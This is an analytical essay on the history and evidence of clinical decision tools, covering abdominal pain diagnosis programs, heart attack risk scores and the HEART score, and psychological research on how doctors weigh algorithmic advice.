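The fall in deaths could easily be due to chance, but the other changes are too large for that. Unnecessary operations also fell, from 313 a year to 174.

The program's own accuracy was much lower than in Leeds. It was right in 68.2% of the 5,739 cases that doctors or research assistants ran through it and that had a known final diagnosis. That was about 23 percentage points better than the first doctors did before the program was introduced, but only 3 points better than they did during the test period. The figure slightly understates the program's accuracy, because doctors didn't run the cases they considered obvious. With those included, it rises to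 just over 70%, but the surgical teams still did better once they had investigated the patient. The program's advantage was therefore mainly over inexperienced doctors, and it was small when those doctors had help.

### Problems with comparing before and after

Most of these figures come from a before-and-after comparison, so a better group of junior doctors or a new consultant could account for some of the improvement. Adams and colleagues checked that the patients' ages, sexes, diagnoses and rate of arrival were similar in both periods, but they could not check everything. They also staggered the study in four of the hospitals to correct for the Hawthorne effect, which is that people may work better when someone is studying them.

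Changes in record-keeping can also make care look better. Adams and colleagues counted a missing diagnosis as an error, so accuracy rose partly because doctors gave a diagnosis more often. The share of patients for whom the first doctor gave none fell from 14% to 2%. This doesn't explain the whole gain, because firm but wrong diagnoses also fell, from 44% to 31%.

The researchers judged each first diagnosis by following the patient until discharge or death and comparing it with the final diagnosis. This check was less reliable when a doctor decided that the pain was non-specific and sent the patient straight home, because the final diagnosis might then largely repeat the first. More patients went straight home in the test period, which could have raised the measured accuracy even if the doctors' judgement had stayed the same. The figures for perforated appendices are more trustworthy in this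 respect, since a surgeon can see whether an appendix has burst.

### Forms, feedback and the computer

At four of the hospitals, Adams and colleagues also compared different kinds of help by dividing 112 doctors into four groups. Every doctor filled in a structured form listing what to ask and examine. One group had only the form, another could also use the computer, a third received reports on how accurate their own diagnoses had been, and the fourth had all three.

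| Help given | First diagnosis correct |
|---|---|
| None (earlier period) | 45.7% |
| Form | 56.7% |
| Form and computer | 64.8% |
| Form, computer and feedback | 68% or higher on average in every hospital |

The form accounted for 11 of the 19 points gained by doctors who had both the form and the computer. Doctors using it had to ask about every item on a list that de Dombal's team had spent years refining. In *Déjà vu in healthcare AI*, Wong, Evans and colleagues (2026) add that doctors given the form and feedback did nearly as well as those with the full system. One of them, Susan Clamp, had worked on the original program. They conclude that changes in how doctors worked, including more disciplined data collection, mattered more than the computer's advice.

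The computer still seems to have helped. The 8-point difference between the form alone and the form with the computer is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, because the groups worked over the same period. It may understate the computer's effect if doctors with the computer passed on what they had learnt to colleagues without it. At some hospitals that had used the program for years, perforations and unnecessary operations also rose towards their old levels when the computer was unavailable, although doctors were still filling in the forms.

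de Dombal, Dallos and McAdam (1991), in *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care*, tested another way of using the computer. They studied 12,506 patients at Whipps Cross Hospital in London and Airedale General Hospital in West Yorkshire. Forms with live computer advice gave better results than forms alone, but forms with a computer teaching package did at least as well as forms with live advice. If doctors can learn most of what a program has to offer, as they also seem to have done with one cardiac score, they may have good reason to stop consulting it.

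Forms don't always help, though. *Impact of Clinical Experience and Diagnostic Performance* (Laurell, Hansson and Gunnarsson, 2015) describes a Swedish hospital where doctors' first diagnoses were right for 58% of 790 patients in 1996, and for 54% of 3,073 over the next few years, when they used a structured form. The researchers waited at least a year before settling the final diagnosis, so they were less likely to count an early mistake as correct. This is also a before-and-after comparison, but it suggests that the British doctors may have improved partly because of the training and attention that came with the forms.

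Liu and colleagues looked for randomised trials of decision tools for abdominal pain and found only one that met their criteria, with 5,193 patients. Doctors without a decision tool admitted 42.8% of patients, while those with various combinations of help admitted 34.2% to 38.5%. Rates of perforated appendices and unnecessary operations did not clearly differ.

Even this trial may not be a randomised comparison of help with no help. Adams and colleagues report the same admission rate, 42.8%, for Whipps Cross before the program arrived, and their total for that hospital is 5,194 patients, one more than in the trial. The "unaided" doctors were almost certainly the Whipps Cross doctors of that earlier period. If so, doctors were randomised only between kinds of help, and the evidence that help reduced admissions comes from another before-and-after comparison.

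In 1992, Wellwood, Johannessen and Spiegelhalter, who had all worked on the 1986 study, traced nearly all of the program's benefit to more accurate diagnosis of non-specific pain. This fits the trial's results, in which doctors became better at recognising patients who could safely go home. The program therefore probably helped mainly by reducing over-triage. That helps patients and crowded hospitals, but a surgeon looking for fewer burst appendices might not have noticed it.

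### Five of seven districts give up

In 1987 seven district health authorities in north-west England introduced the program on a trial basis. After 12 months only two still used it routinely. For *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (1993), Clyma and Lancaster interviewed people involved in each district, including the chief executive, the consultant responsible for the program and clerical staff. They identified three main causes of the drop in use: consultants did not support the program, junior doctors viewed it negatively, and there was too little clerical help.

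None of the three is a complaint that the program gave wrong answers, although doubts about its accuracy could explain the doctors' lack of enthusiasm. Clyma and Lancaster name no junior doctors among the interviewees, so the account of the juniors' attitude may be second-hand.

The 1986 study had already shown how much the program depended on clerical help. Among patients whose doctors had access to immediate computer advice, the doctor used the computer in only 44.5% of cases, and a research assistant used it in another 29.6%. Some of the hospitals paid an assistant, usually part-time, at an average cost of £3,000 a year, which was more than the computer had cost.

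Of the 76 doctors in that study who answered a survey, only four disapproved of the program on principle, and 94% thought it should be more widely available. But about 30% said it took too long when they were busy. Hasman says the desktop version took five minutes per patient, which he considers far too long for a doctor who sees 15 to 20 patients a day. If a quarter of those patients had abdominal pain, the program would take about 20 to 25 minutes of the doctor's day, much of it spent copying answers from a form into a computer. The doctor would gain little from this for patients whose diagnosis seemed obvious.

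Airedale, by contrast, kept the program for 12 years. One of its surgeons, W. A. McAdam, had tested it there before the 1986 study and was still publishing research on it with de Dombal in 1991. In the north-west, each district had a consultant who was officially responsible for the program, but Clyma and Lancaster found consultant support lacking. The same program became routine in one place and disappeared within a year in another. McAdam's interest may explain the difference, but one hospital and seven districts are too few to prove it.

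### Weaker results away from Leeds

Some doctors had better reasons to doubt the program than lack of time. Wong and colleagues report that the Leeds program's accuracy dropped significantly when researchers tried it on patients in Copenhagen. The Leeds team later drew on records from many countries, and differences between hospitals became much smaller. A British group tested the program on 1,196 patients in a city emergency department, which saw a much broader mix of diseases than a surgical ward. Doctors there were right 65.6% of the time without it and 65% with it.

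The most damaging results came from Scotland. In *How accurate is computer-aided diagnosis?*, Sutton (1989) tested an abdominal pain program and an amended version of it on 6,962 cases at three hospitals. The original was right in 48% to 59% of cases, the amended version in 56% to 62%, and the doctors in 65%. Sutton concluded that programs of this kind had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain.

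That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The original program in Sutton's comparison had no categories for gynaecological or urinary causes, though the Leeds team had by then added them to its own version. Sutton also left out patients who never received a definite diagnosis, and doctors made little use of the computer and forms in part of the study. A program can be less accurate than a doctor and still help by suggesting something the doctor has missed. But on average, doctors in those hospitals would have been right more often by overriding the program at every disagreement than by always following it.

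Wong and colleagues describe another Scottish centre where the program at first outperformed all the clinicians. Over 15 years its accuracy fell from 78% to 55%, below that of the resident doctors, whose accuracy stayed about the same. The patients or the way doctors recorded findings may have changed while the program's data stayed the same. Another explanation, which Clamp offers but the team never published, is that doctors gradually stopped using the program for obvious cases.

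The second explanation could account for the whole fall without any change in the program. Suppose the program is right in 95% of obvious cases and 55% of difficult ones. If half the cases are obvious and doctors enter every case, its accuracy is 75%. If they enter only the difficult cases, its accuracy is 55%. Comparing that 55% with the doctors' accuracy on all their patients would make the program look worse than it is. Without knowing which cases doctors skipped, nobody can tell how much of the decline came from the change in which cases they entered.

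The wider research on abdominal pain tools is consistent with the results outside Leeds. Liu and colleagues pooled 13 studies that compared tools directly with unaided doctors. The tools' false-alarm rate was 38% lower than the doctors'. Their rate of missed cases was 34% higher, although the uncertainty range included no difference. Liu and colleagues therefore considered the tools potentially useful for confirming appendicitis but not for ruling it out. This conclusion would support a doctor who refused to send a patient home based only on a program's output.

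Liu and colleagues also found that tools performed much better in the hospitals that had developed them. The diagnostic odds ratio, which multiplies the odds of correctly flagging a sick patient by the odds of correctly clearing a well one, was 8.2 times higher there. A tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has odds of 9 to 1 on each, so its ratio is 81. If that were its result at home, its ratio elsewhere would be about 9.9, equivalent to a sensitivity and specificity of about 76% each. Tools also did better when their own developers evaluated them, and in the 1971 trial the developers tested their program at their own hospital.

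### Did it outperform doctors?

The claim that hospitals dropped a program that outperformed doctors is true of only some places and some doctors. In Leeds the program beat experienced surgeons by 12 percentage points. In the 1986 study it was far better than junior doctors without help, but only slightly better than those using the forms and the computer. In Sutton's hospitals the doctors did better than the program. The comparison can also depend heavily on the doctor's experience. CLRC, a machine-learning research group, later worked with an Edinburgh hospital to build a program on the same principle. Its simplest version was right for 74% of patients, compared with 61% for junior doctors, 65% for registrars and 76% for consultants. Consultants had to decide whether to support such a program, but they had the least to gain from its advice.

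The US Navy had more to gain, because its submarines carried no doctors. Rodman describes a test that began in 1978 at a naval hospital in San Diego, in which medical corpsmen using the program were almost as accurate as emergency doctors. The Navy then put the program on submarines, where recognising harmless pain could avoid a dangerous evacuation.

Development of the program largely stalled after de Dombal died in 1995. Hospitals could also replace it with computed tomography (CT) without losing accuracy. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which CT scans had a sensitivity and specificity of 93% to 98% for suspected appendicitis, well above what the program had achieved outside Leeds.

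The five north-western districts stopped using the program before CT was an established alternative. Their patients probably lost some benefit, mainly the chance to avoid an unnecessary hospital stay. How much they lost depends on what replaced the program. If the 1986 results applied there, a district that kept the paper forms could have kept more than half of the improvement in first diagnoses. Liu and colleagues later estimated that a paper checklist was likely to be 100 to 900 times more cost-effective than a computer tool, under their assumptions. A district that dropped the forms as well as the computer would have lost the cheapest and possibly most useful part of the system.

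## The heart attack risk scores that emergency doctors ignored

When a patient arrived with chest pain, emergency doctors mainly had to decide whether to admit them and to which unit. Patients were monitored most closely in the coronary care unit, where nurses track heart rhythm continuously and can treat a cardiac arrest at once. In the early 1980s, American hospitals admitted about 1.5 million people a year to these units with suspected heart attacks or unstable angina, and about half turned out to have neither.

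Doctors had good reason to lean towards admission. *Evaluation of the Patient with Acute Chest Pain* (Lee and Goldman, 2000) puts the short-term death rate at about 25% for patients sent home with an undiagnosed heart attack, at least twice what it would have been if they had been admitted. In the 1980s, emergency departments mistakenly sent home about 4% of the heart attack patients who came to them.

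An unnecessary night in coronary care did much less harm than a missed heart attack, but it was expensive and unpleasant. In *Evaluation of Two Acute Cardiac Ischemia Decision-Support Tools*, Green and Smith (1988) report that a small hospital in rural Michigan charged $990 a day for coronary care and $597 for an ordinary bed with a heart monitor. They describe the coronary care unit as noisy, hard to sleep in and alarming for patients and their families. Doctors could use the monitored bed for low-risk patients instead of sending them home.

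### An equation and a flowchart

In 1984, Pozen, D'Agostino and Selker published the score that doctors in Pittsburgh left unused. It estimates the probability of acute cardiac ischemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, from seven yes-or-no inputs. Green and Smith print the formula, and Medical Algorithms' *Revised instrument of Pozen et al* shows how to code the answers. If the formula is rearranged to work like the invented score earlier, the total starts at −3.17 and the doctor adds a number for each finding. The ST segment and T wave are the parts of the ECG tracing after each heartbeat's main spike.

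| Finding | Add |
|---|---|
| Pain or pressure in the chest or left arm | 1.00 |
| That pain is the main complaint | 0.71 |
| Previous heart attack | 0.42 |
| Has used nitroglycerin for chest pain | 0.51 |
| ST segment flattened or straightened | 0.83 |
| ST segment raised or lowered by at least 1 mm (counts as two inputs) | 1.60, replacing the 0.83 |
| T wave inverted or unusually tall | 1.13 |

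A man who comes in mainly because of chest pain, with no heart history and a normal ECG, has a total of −1.46 and a risk of 19%. If his ECG shows a lowered ST segment and inverted T waves, his total is 1.27 and his risk is 78%. His age and how long the pain has lasted don't affect the result. The instrument has no threshold, so a doctor who gets 28% has to decide whether that is high enough for coronary care.

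Lee Goldman's group designed a flowchart that predicts only heart attacks and recommends coronary care when the probability of one is at least 7%. Medical Algorithms' *Protocol for evaluating patients with chest pain in the emergency department* lists the flowchart's questions and the 14 groups into which it sorts patients. The first question is whether the ECG shows certain changes, "not known to be old", that suggest a heart attack. Of the patients for whom the answer was yes, 75% had a heart attack.

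Suppose two patients have chest pain that began today and spreads to the left arm, with normal ECGs and no heart history. One is 35. The protocol puts her in a group with a 2% rate of heart attack and recommends against coronary care. The other is 60, so the protocol requires more questions. His pain isn't stabbing, doesn't spread to his back, abdomen or legs, and isn't reproduced by pressing on his chest. These answers put him in a group with a 17% rate, for which the protocol recommends coronary care. The protocol isn't entirely consistent with its own threshold, because it recommends against coronary care for one group with an 8% rate.

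When Goldman's group tested the protocol against doctors' own decisions, it detected 88% of heart attacks and the doctors detected 87.8%. Its specificity was 74%, against 71% for the doctors, so following it would have kept three more of every 100 patients without heart attacks out of coronary care. Few doctors would notice this improvement in their own patients.

### The trial that made the case for a score

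Pozen and colleagues built their score using data from 2,801 patients, then tested it on 2,320 more at six New England hospitals, from city teaching hospitals to rural ones. When doctors had the score, coronary care admissions of patients without ischemia fell by 30%, and the share of coronary care patients without ischemia fell from 44% to 33%. Pozen and colleagues reported no increase in missed cases and estimated that wide use could prevent more than 250,000 coronary care admissions a year in the United States.

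An emergency doctor disputed the safety claim in a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *Predictive Instrument to Improve Coronary-Care-Unit Admission Practices* (1984). The doctor pointed out that the rate of missed diagnoses was 2.5% without the score and 3.3% with it. Among the 1,288 patients in the group with the score, that difference would mean about ten more people with heart attacks sent home. It could easily be due to chance, but the trial also couldn't rule out an increase of about two percentage points, or 28 patients. A doctor who thought emptier beds didn't justify ten more missed heart attacks had a reasonable objection, even though the trial had not shown that the score caused the extra misses.

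The 30% fall is also open to question. Some of it may be a Hawthorne effect, which the later researchers Green and Mehr thought the trial had not properly ruled out. A research assistant also calculated the score and gave it to the doctors in the trial, which is help that most hospitals would not provide.

### How Pittsburgh doctors came to reject the score

Corey and Merenstein wanted to know what would happen without that help. Their hospital had 250 beds, and its emergency department employed full-time emergency doctors, part-time private doctors and doctors in training working extra shifts. They explained the score to the staff, gave them reprints of the original studies and stressed the good results.

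For the first five months, from October 1984, Corey and Merenstein ran a randomised trial. Each enrolled patient got a sealed worksheet with the same seven questions, but only half the worksheets included the table that turned the answers into a score. Doctors and nurses enrolled 58 of 462 eligible patients, or 12.6%. Corey and Merenstein thought the consent form and randomisation had put busy staff off, so they dropped both and left the worksheets in a dispenser for doctors to use as they liked. Use fell to the 2 in 71 mentioned at the start.

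The score was reasonably accurate in Pittsburgh. It was well calibrated, and it gave patients with ischemia an average risk of 52.5%, compared with 28.1% for the others. Whether it improved care is less clear. Doctors sent 16 patients to the intermediate care unit, one step below coronary care. Of these, 71% of the patients in the group without the score turned out not to have ischemia, compared with none in the group with it. Among the 22 patients sent to coronary care, the figure was lower in the group without the score (18%) than in the group with it (45%). For all monitored beds together, it was 39% without the score and 25% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

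The six doctors who had used the score most answered three questions about it:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the score give you information you do not already have? | 0 | 6 |
| Is the time it takes to calculate a problem? | 1 | 5 |
| Should its use continue after the study? | 0 | 6 |

Time was one of the main complaints about the Leeds program, but only one of these six doctors said it was a problem. Their colleagues who had rarely or never filled in a worksheet might have answered differently.

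More than one doctor also pointed out, without being asked, that a patient with an old right bundle branch block could get the same score as a patient whose ECG showed a heart attack in progress. Right bundle branch block is a fault in the heart's electrical conduction that a patient may have had for years. It often inverts T waves and can lower the ST segment, and the instrument has no input for whether a change is old. If chest pain was the main complaint, both patients could score 78%. Doctors who saw this happen trusted the score less in later cases, a reaction to visible error that psychologists have since studied in the laboratory. Goldman's protocol avoids the mistake if the hospital has an earlier ECG to compare.

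In the commentary on the study, Gehlbach asked whether one possible error was enough reason to reject the score outright, since no diagnostic method is free of error. The question was fair, because a doctor could have ignored the score for patients with a known block and used it for everyone else. The score was also well calibrated in Pittsburgh, where the results included any patients with old blocks, so the error cannot have distorted the overall figures much.

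But the doctors had seen very few other scores. The six accounted for 64% of enrolled patients, or about six patients each, and only half of the worksheets had the scoring table, so each doctor had seen about three scores on average. If one was plainly wrong, that was a third of the doctor's experience with the tool.

Three scores were also too few to show a doctor how useful the tool was. Corey and Merenstein calculated that even in the successful 1984 trial, the score changed the decision for only about one in 16 patients with chest pain. At that rate, a doctor who sees three scores has less than a one in five chance of seeing any of them change a decision. The rate was low because the 30% reduction applied only to patients who would have gone to coronary care without having ischemia. The one in 16 figure implies that these patients made up about 21% of the total, since 30% of 21% is about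 6%.

Doctors would also easily miss a decision that the score had changed. When a patient without ischemia spends an uneventful night in an ordinary bed instead of coronary care, the doctor never learns that the score spared that patient an uncomfortable and expensive night. Corey and Merenstein suggested that the score too rarely gave a "dramatic or memorable result" for doctors to think it worthwhile.

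### Giving doctors the advice without being asked

The Pittsburgh doctors had to fetch a form and add up the score themselves. Lee, Pearson and Johnson (1995) removed that work at an urban teaching hospital by giving doctors risk estimates and recommendations on flowsheets and stickers, first in the emergency department and then before each morning's ward round. Doctors had the advice for five weeks, then, after a two-week gap, worked without it for five weeks. The researchers repeated this cycle six times, with 1,921 patients in all.

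| | With advice | Without advice |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted to hospital | 52% | 51% |
| Admitted to coronary care | 10% | 10% |
| Average stay | 4.9 days | 4.9 days |
| Average cost | $7,822 | $7,955 |

The trial gives fairly firm evidence that the advice did not reduce hospital admissions by more than about four percentage points, assuming the periods with and without advice had similar numbers of patients. The evidence on cost is much weaker, because costs varied so widely between patients that the advice could have saved $1,300 per patient without the trial detecting it. Only 10% of patients went to coronary care in either period, so the advice could do little to reduce needless admissions there.

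Some of the same researchers had tried something simpler at a university hospital and published the results in 1994. They attached a validated chest pain rule to the back of the emergency department's patient forms and had 68 doctors fill in a questionnaire as they made each decision. The doctors said they had looked at the rule for 115 of 252 patients (46%) and that it had changed one decision.

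If the rule had been as influential as the score in the 1984 trial, 115 consultations should have changed about seven decisions. Doctors reported only one, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But a doctor who hesitates, reads the rule and then decides may not notice its influence or want to admit it. Doctors most often said they disregarded the rule because they were confident in their own judgement or lacked time. More senior doctors were less likely to use it.

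Lee and Goldman, who worked on these tools for years, later accepted that such algorithms had little effect in routine practice on doctors without training in them. They attributed this to doctors being too busy, being unsure the algorithms were worth using, or fearing the clinical and legal consequences of sending home someone who turned out to have had a heart attack.

### A Michigan hospital where a talk was enough

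In *What Alters Physicians' Decisions to Admit to the Coronary Care Unit?*, Green and Mehr (1997) set out to test Pozen and colleagues' score at the rural Michigan hospital. Emergency doctors there usually decided whether to admit a patient. A senior resident on the family practice ward then chose between coronary care and an ordinary bed with a heart monitor, and a supervising doctor approved the choice.

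In 1984 and 1985 these doctors had sent nearly everyone with suspected ischemia to coronary care. In November 1987 Green presented those figures at a department meeting and described the score. The trial began the following July and ran for a year. Every other week, Green and Mehr gave the doctors pocket cards showing the score's probabilities, and they collected them in between.

| Period | Patients | Sent to coronary care |
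|---|---|---|
| January 1984 to September 1985 | 108 | 90% |
| January to June 1988, after the talk | 50 | 56% |
| July 1988 to June 1989, weeks with cards | 30 | 57% |
| July 1988 to June 1989, weeks without cards | 59 | 53% |
| July to December 1989, after the cards | 45 | 64% |

The share of patients sent to coronary care fell sharply before anyone had a card. In the first period the doctors sent 97 patients to coronary care and 11 elsewhere, odds of 8.8 to 1. In the first half of 1988 they sent 28 and 22, or 1.3 to 1. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an odds ratio of 0.14, or 0.165 after adjusting for patients' age, sex and risk score. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no change. The adjusted odds ratio for weeks with cards compared with weeks without was 1.046.

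During the trial year, the doctors still sent 13 of the 15 patients who had heart attacks to coronary care. Overall, their decisions after the talk were as accurate as the score at its best threshold, whether or not they had the score available.

Green and Mehr think the doctors learnt from the talk which few facts matter and then did without the arithmetic. In interviews, some held months later, the doctors could not remember the probabilities on the cards but could accurately list the factors behind them. Green and Mehr also tested two rules simple enough to apply from memory, and both did as well as the full formula. One sends a patient to coronary care if more than two of the score's findings are present. The other does so if the ECG shows ST changes, or if chest pain is the main complaint and any other finding is present.

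This evidence is suggestive, but it has gaps. More than two years separated the two periods, and many of the doctors changed. A general trend towards fewer coronary care admissions could have produced the same figures, although private doctors at the same hospital used the unit about as much as before. The comparison between weeks with and without cards involved only 89 patients, and its uncertainty range, from 0.36 to 3.0, is consistent with the cards having a large effect in either direction.

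Besides describing a score, the talk told the doctors that they were putting too many people in coronary care, and colleagues often commented on low-risk admissions at later meetings. *Making Decisions About Admitting Patients to Coronary Care Units* (Hagen, 1997), an editorial published with the study, gives much of the credit to this continuing feedback. The doctors may already have known which patients were at low risk and needed only a reason to act on it. The figures fit this explanation as well as they fit Green and Mehr's.

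### Overconfidence, redundancy and learning

Gehlbach wrote that doctors overrated their own diagnostic skill and felt threatened by a formula that improved on their thinking, but not by a new scanner. Doctors who read the rule on the back of the form and disregarded it often cited confidence in their own judgement, and more senior doctors tended to use it less. But senior doctors may also have had less to gain from the rule, as consultants did from the abdominal pain programs. Goldman's protocol was only three percentage points better than doctors on specificity and no better on sensitivity, so doctors who trusted their own judgement over it gave up little accuracy. The 1984 trial doesn't settle whether doctors were overconfident, because it compared doctors who had the score with doctors who didn't, and not the score itself with doctors.

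Some evidence suggests that doctors had more to learn than they thought. Qamar, McPherson and colleagues (1999), in *The Goldman algorithm revisited*, applied Goldman's protocol to 200 patients whom doctors at a community hospital had admitted with suspected heart attacks. It identified all 137 who had one and would have kept 33 of the others out of coronary care. The researchers also studied 762 patients with chest pain whom doctors had admitted with a different diagnosis. Of these, 27 had heart attacks, and the protocol flagged 23 of them. This looks like a serious failure of unaided judgement, though the study's summary does not give the number of false alarms among the other 735 patients. If the protocol flagged roughly a quarter of them, as its specificity elsewhere would predict, doctors would have had to act on about 190 false alarms to catch those 23 heart attacks. For the 200 suspected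 cases, the researchers also collected the protocol's inputs up to 24 hours after admission, when the diagnosis may have been clearer.

The Pittsburgh doctors' own explanation was that the score added nothing. That was to be expected, because they already had all seven facts that went into it. Any benefit had to come from combining those facts more consistently, which a doctor can't easily see one patient at a time. Still, their explanation roughly fits the results, since a tool that changes one decision in 16 adds a little information, but nothing a doctor could use in the other 15 cases. It also fits the hospital where doctors read the rule 115 times and changed one decision.

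If doctors had instead learnt from the tool, their admission decisions should have improved even when they didn't use it. Only the Michigan study had the earlier figures needed to detect this, so the other trials could have missed it. In Pittsburgh, doctors without the score answered the same seven questions as those with it, so both groups may have learnt what to look for. At the hospital with the stickers, a doctor who learnt something in a week with advice would still know it three weeks later. In both trials, learning would have made the two groups look more alike and the tool look useless. But learning can't fully explain the results, because in some later trials cardiac scores did change decisions.

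The effect on patients depends on why doctors ignored the scores. Where doctors had already learned what the scores taught, patients lost nothing when doctors stopped using the cards, at least until new doctors arrived who had never heard the talk. But some patients without heart trouble spent a night or two in coronary care for no benefit because doctors rejected a score that would have improved their decisions. None of these studies shows that anyone died because a doctor ignored a chest pain score.

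### Troponin and the HEART score

Blood tests for troponin, a protein that leaks into the blood when heart muscle is damaged, changed the problem of diagnosing heart attacks. The tests available in 2000 were unreliable soon after symptoms began. Lee and Goldman cite a rapid version that detected only 33% of heart attacks in patients who arrived within two hours of their first symptoms. Modern high-sensitivity tests detect concentrations 10 to 100 times lower than the older tests did.

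Many emergency departments now use the HEART score, which stands for history, ECG, age, risk factors and troponin. Each item gets 0, 1 or 2 points, so a doctor can add them up without a calculator. A total of 3 or less means low risk. The designers based the score on clinical experience, without statistical fitting.

Doctors do calculate the HEART score, at least when a trial or a hospital asks them to. In *Effect of Using the HEART Score in Patients With Chest Pain*, Poldervaart, Reitsma and colleagues (2017) introduced it at nine Dutch hospitals one after another, in random order. Doctors worked out the score for 97% of patients. The recommendation for low-risk patients was to send them home without further tests. Doctors departed from it in 41% of cases, usually by keeping the patient longer or repeating the troponin test, and admitted only 9%. They gave no reason for just over half of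 these departures, and the most common reason for the rest was intuition. Using the score was safe by the trial's standard, but admissions and other use of care did not change significantly.

American doctors in a more recent study admitted fewer of their low-risk patients. In *Hospital Admission Despite Low-Risk History, Electrocardiogram, Age, Risk factors, and Troponin (HEART)*, Wang, Chou and colleagues (2026) found that doctors in six emergency departments admitted 6.3% of 33,392 people with low scores. Within 30 days, 1.90% of those admitted had died, had a heart attack or undergone a procedure to open or bypass a blocked artery, compared with 0.26% of those sent home. The doctors were evidently not choosing at random, but most of the events among admitted patients were procedures, which doctors are more likely to perform on someone already in hospital. Heart attacks were about equally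 rare in both groups.

With better troponin tests, the rest of the score may matter less. Harris, Heier and colleagues (2026), in *The HEART score has less utility with high sensitivity troponin*, studied 1,014 patients at a Kentucky hospital. The ECG and troponin alone had an AUC of 0.883, compared with 0.876 for the full HEART score. HEART gives a point for bundle branch block and a few similar ECG findings. After adjusting for troponin, the researchers found that patients with these findings had lower odds of serious heart trouble than patients with normal ECGs, which would not have surprised the doctors in Pittsburgh. They suggest that these ECG findings mostly reflect old heart problems, not new ones. But only 46 patients had serious heart trouble, and the researchers warn that the result may be spurious.

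## How clinicians weigh advice that contradicts them

A doctor who disagrees with a risk score can accept it, ignore it, or settle on an estimate in between. Psychologists measure this adjustment as the weight on advice, which is how far a person moves toward the advice divided by the distance between the advice and their first estimate. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 4% risk of needing intensive care, and the model puts the risk at 18%. If the doctor moves to 11%, the weight is 50%. If the hospital escalates patients above a 10% threshold, this doctor would escalate the patient, but one who moved only a third of the way, to 8.7%, would not.

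### How far a doctor should move

The best weight depends on how reliable each estimate is. Assume that neither the doctor nor the model is consistently too high or too low, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If D is the doctor's typical error and M is the model's (strictly, the root-mean-square errors), the most accurate blend of the two gives the advice this weight:

weight on advice = D² / (D² + M²)

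If a doctor's estimates are typically off by 20 percentage points and a model's by 10, the doctor should give the model's advice a weight of 400/500, or 80%. If the errors are reversed, the best weight is 20%. The table shows the typical error of the blended estimate in both cases.

| Weight on advice | Doctor off by 20, model by 10 | Doctor off by 10, model by 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.0 | 10.0 |
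| 20% | 16.1 | 8.9 |
| 33% | 13.7 | 9.4 |
| 50% | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| 80% | 8.9 | 16.1 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 20.0 |

In experiments, people typically move about a third of the way towards advice. A doctor who does this with the poor model makes an error almost as small as it could be, but with the good model the error is about 50% larger than it needs to be. A doctor who gives the poor model a weight of 80% does worse than one who ignores it.

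Doctor and model often make the same mistakes, because both rely on the same nurse's note or the same scan. If C is the correlation between their errors, the formula becomes:

weight on advice = (D² − C·D·M) / (D² + M² − 2·C·D·M)

With the good model and a correlation of 0.5, the best weight to give the model is 100%. The doctor's estimate then adds nothing, because the model's figure already includes whatever the doctor gets right. But a doctor who has noticed something that nobody recorded should give the model less weight.

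### Abandoning a better forecaster

Few people know their own typical error. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave people a chance to learn theirs. In the first of five studies, 361 people forecast business students' class percentiles from eight facts, such as test scores and work experience. Some first made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true answer after each. Others watched a statistical model make 15, a third group saw both records, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students would determine their cash bonus.

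The model's forecasts for those ten students missed by 22 percentiles on average, while people's own missed by 27, so betting on the model would have earned $1.78 instead of $1.38. But people who had watched the model were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat them. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for preferring human judgement to a model even after seeing the model do better.

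On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 among people who had seen neither the model's record nor their own, and 2.49 among those who had watched the model. Seeing their own errors, which were larger than the model's, hardly affected people's confidence in themselves.

Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. If the students' percentiles were evenly spread, guessing 50 every time would have missed by 25 points on average. The model did only a little better than that, and the participants did a little worse. The participants were wrong not to lose confidence in their own predictions too.

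The same defence does not work for two of the later studies, in which 1,446 people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. The model's rankings were off by about four places and people's by about eight, yet watching the model still made people less likely to choose it. The Pittsburgh doctors who lost faith in the heart score after one plainly wrong result reacted similarly.

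### When people prefer the algorithm

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports what looks like the opposite, with people relying more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. The researchers asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then told them all that the answer might be 163 pounds, one pound below the truth. On average, people who thought this figure came from an algorithm moved their guesses 45% of the way toward it, compared with 30% for those who thought it came from other people. The same pattern held for forecasts of hit songs and romantic attraction.

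The two sets of results are compatible. Logg and colleagues did not show people the algorithm's mistakes, and people in the 2015 studies avoided the model only after they had seen it make mistakes.

People are also less willing to use an algorithm when it would replace their own judgement rather than someone else's. When Logg and colleagues ran the airline task without showing any record of past performance, 88% of people chose the model over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves. Experts also used advice less. Seventy national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary people who believed their advice came from an algorithm. That comparison rests on only three forecasts, and the advice for one of them was badly wrong.

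A doctor who overrides a triage model is usually an expert, is defending a personal judgement and has seen the model make mistakes. All three factors suggest aversion to the model's advice, although neither team studied clinicians. Giving doctors some control over the result may reduce that aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly.

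People can also prefer an algorithm and still use it too little. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told some people that their advice was an algorithm's estimate based on 314 people's guesses. This group should have adopted the advice almost completely, but moved only 34% of the way from their own estimate toward it. The researchers told others that the advice was one random person's guess. That group should have moved halfway and moved 24%, so they underused their advice by less.

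### Doctors who meet the model halfway

Doctors in Vienna gave a computer's advice about the same weight whether or not it came with an explanation. *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023) describes how 32 anaesthesia and intensive care doctors had up to four hours to work through the records of 59 critically ill patients. For each patient, the doctor estimated the chance of survival with intensive care, saw a computer's estimate, made a second estimate and decided whether to admit the patient to intensive care.

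The median weight on advice was 33%, but few doctors consistently moved a third of the way toward the advice. In 30% of cases doctors did not move at all, and in the rest the median weight was 50%. They seem mostly to have either dismissed the advice or moved about halfway toward it, and neither response depends much on how reliable the advice is.

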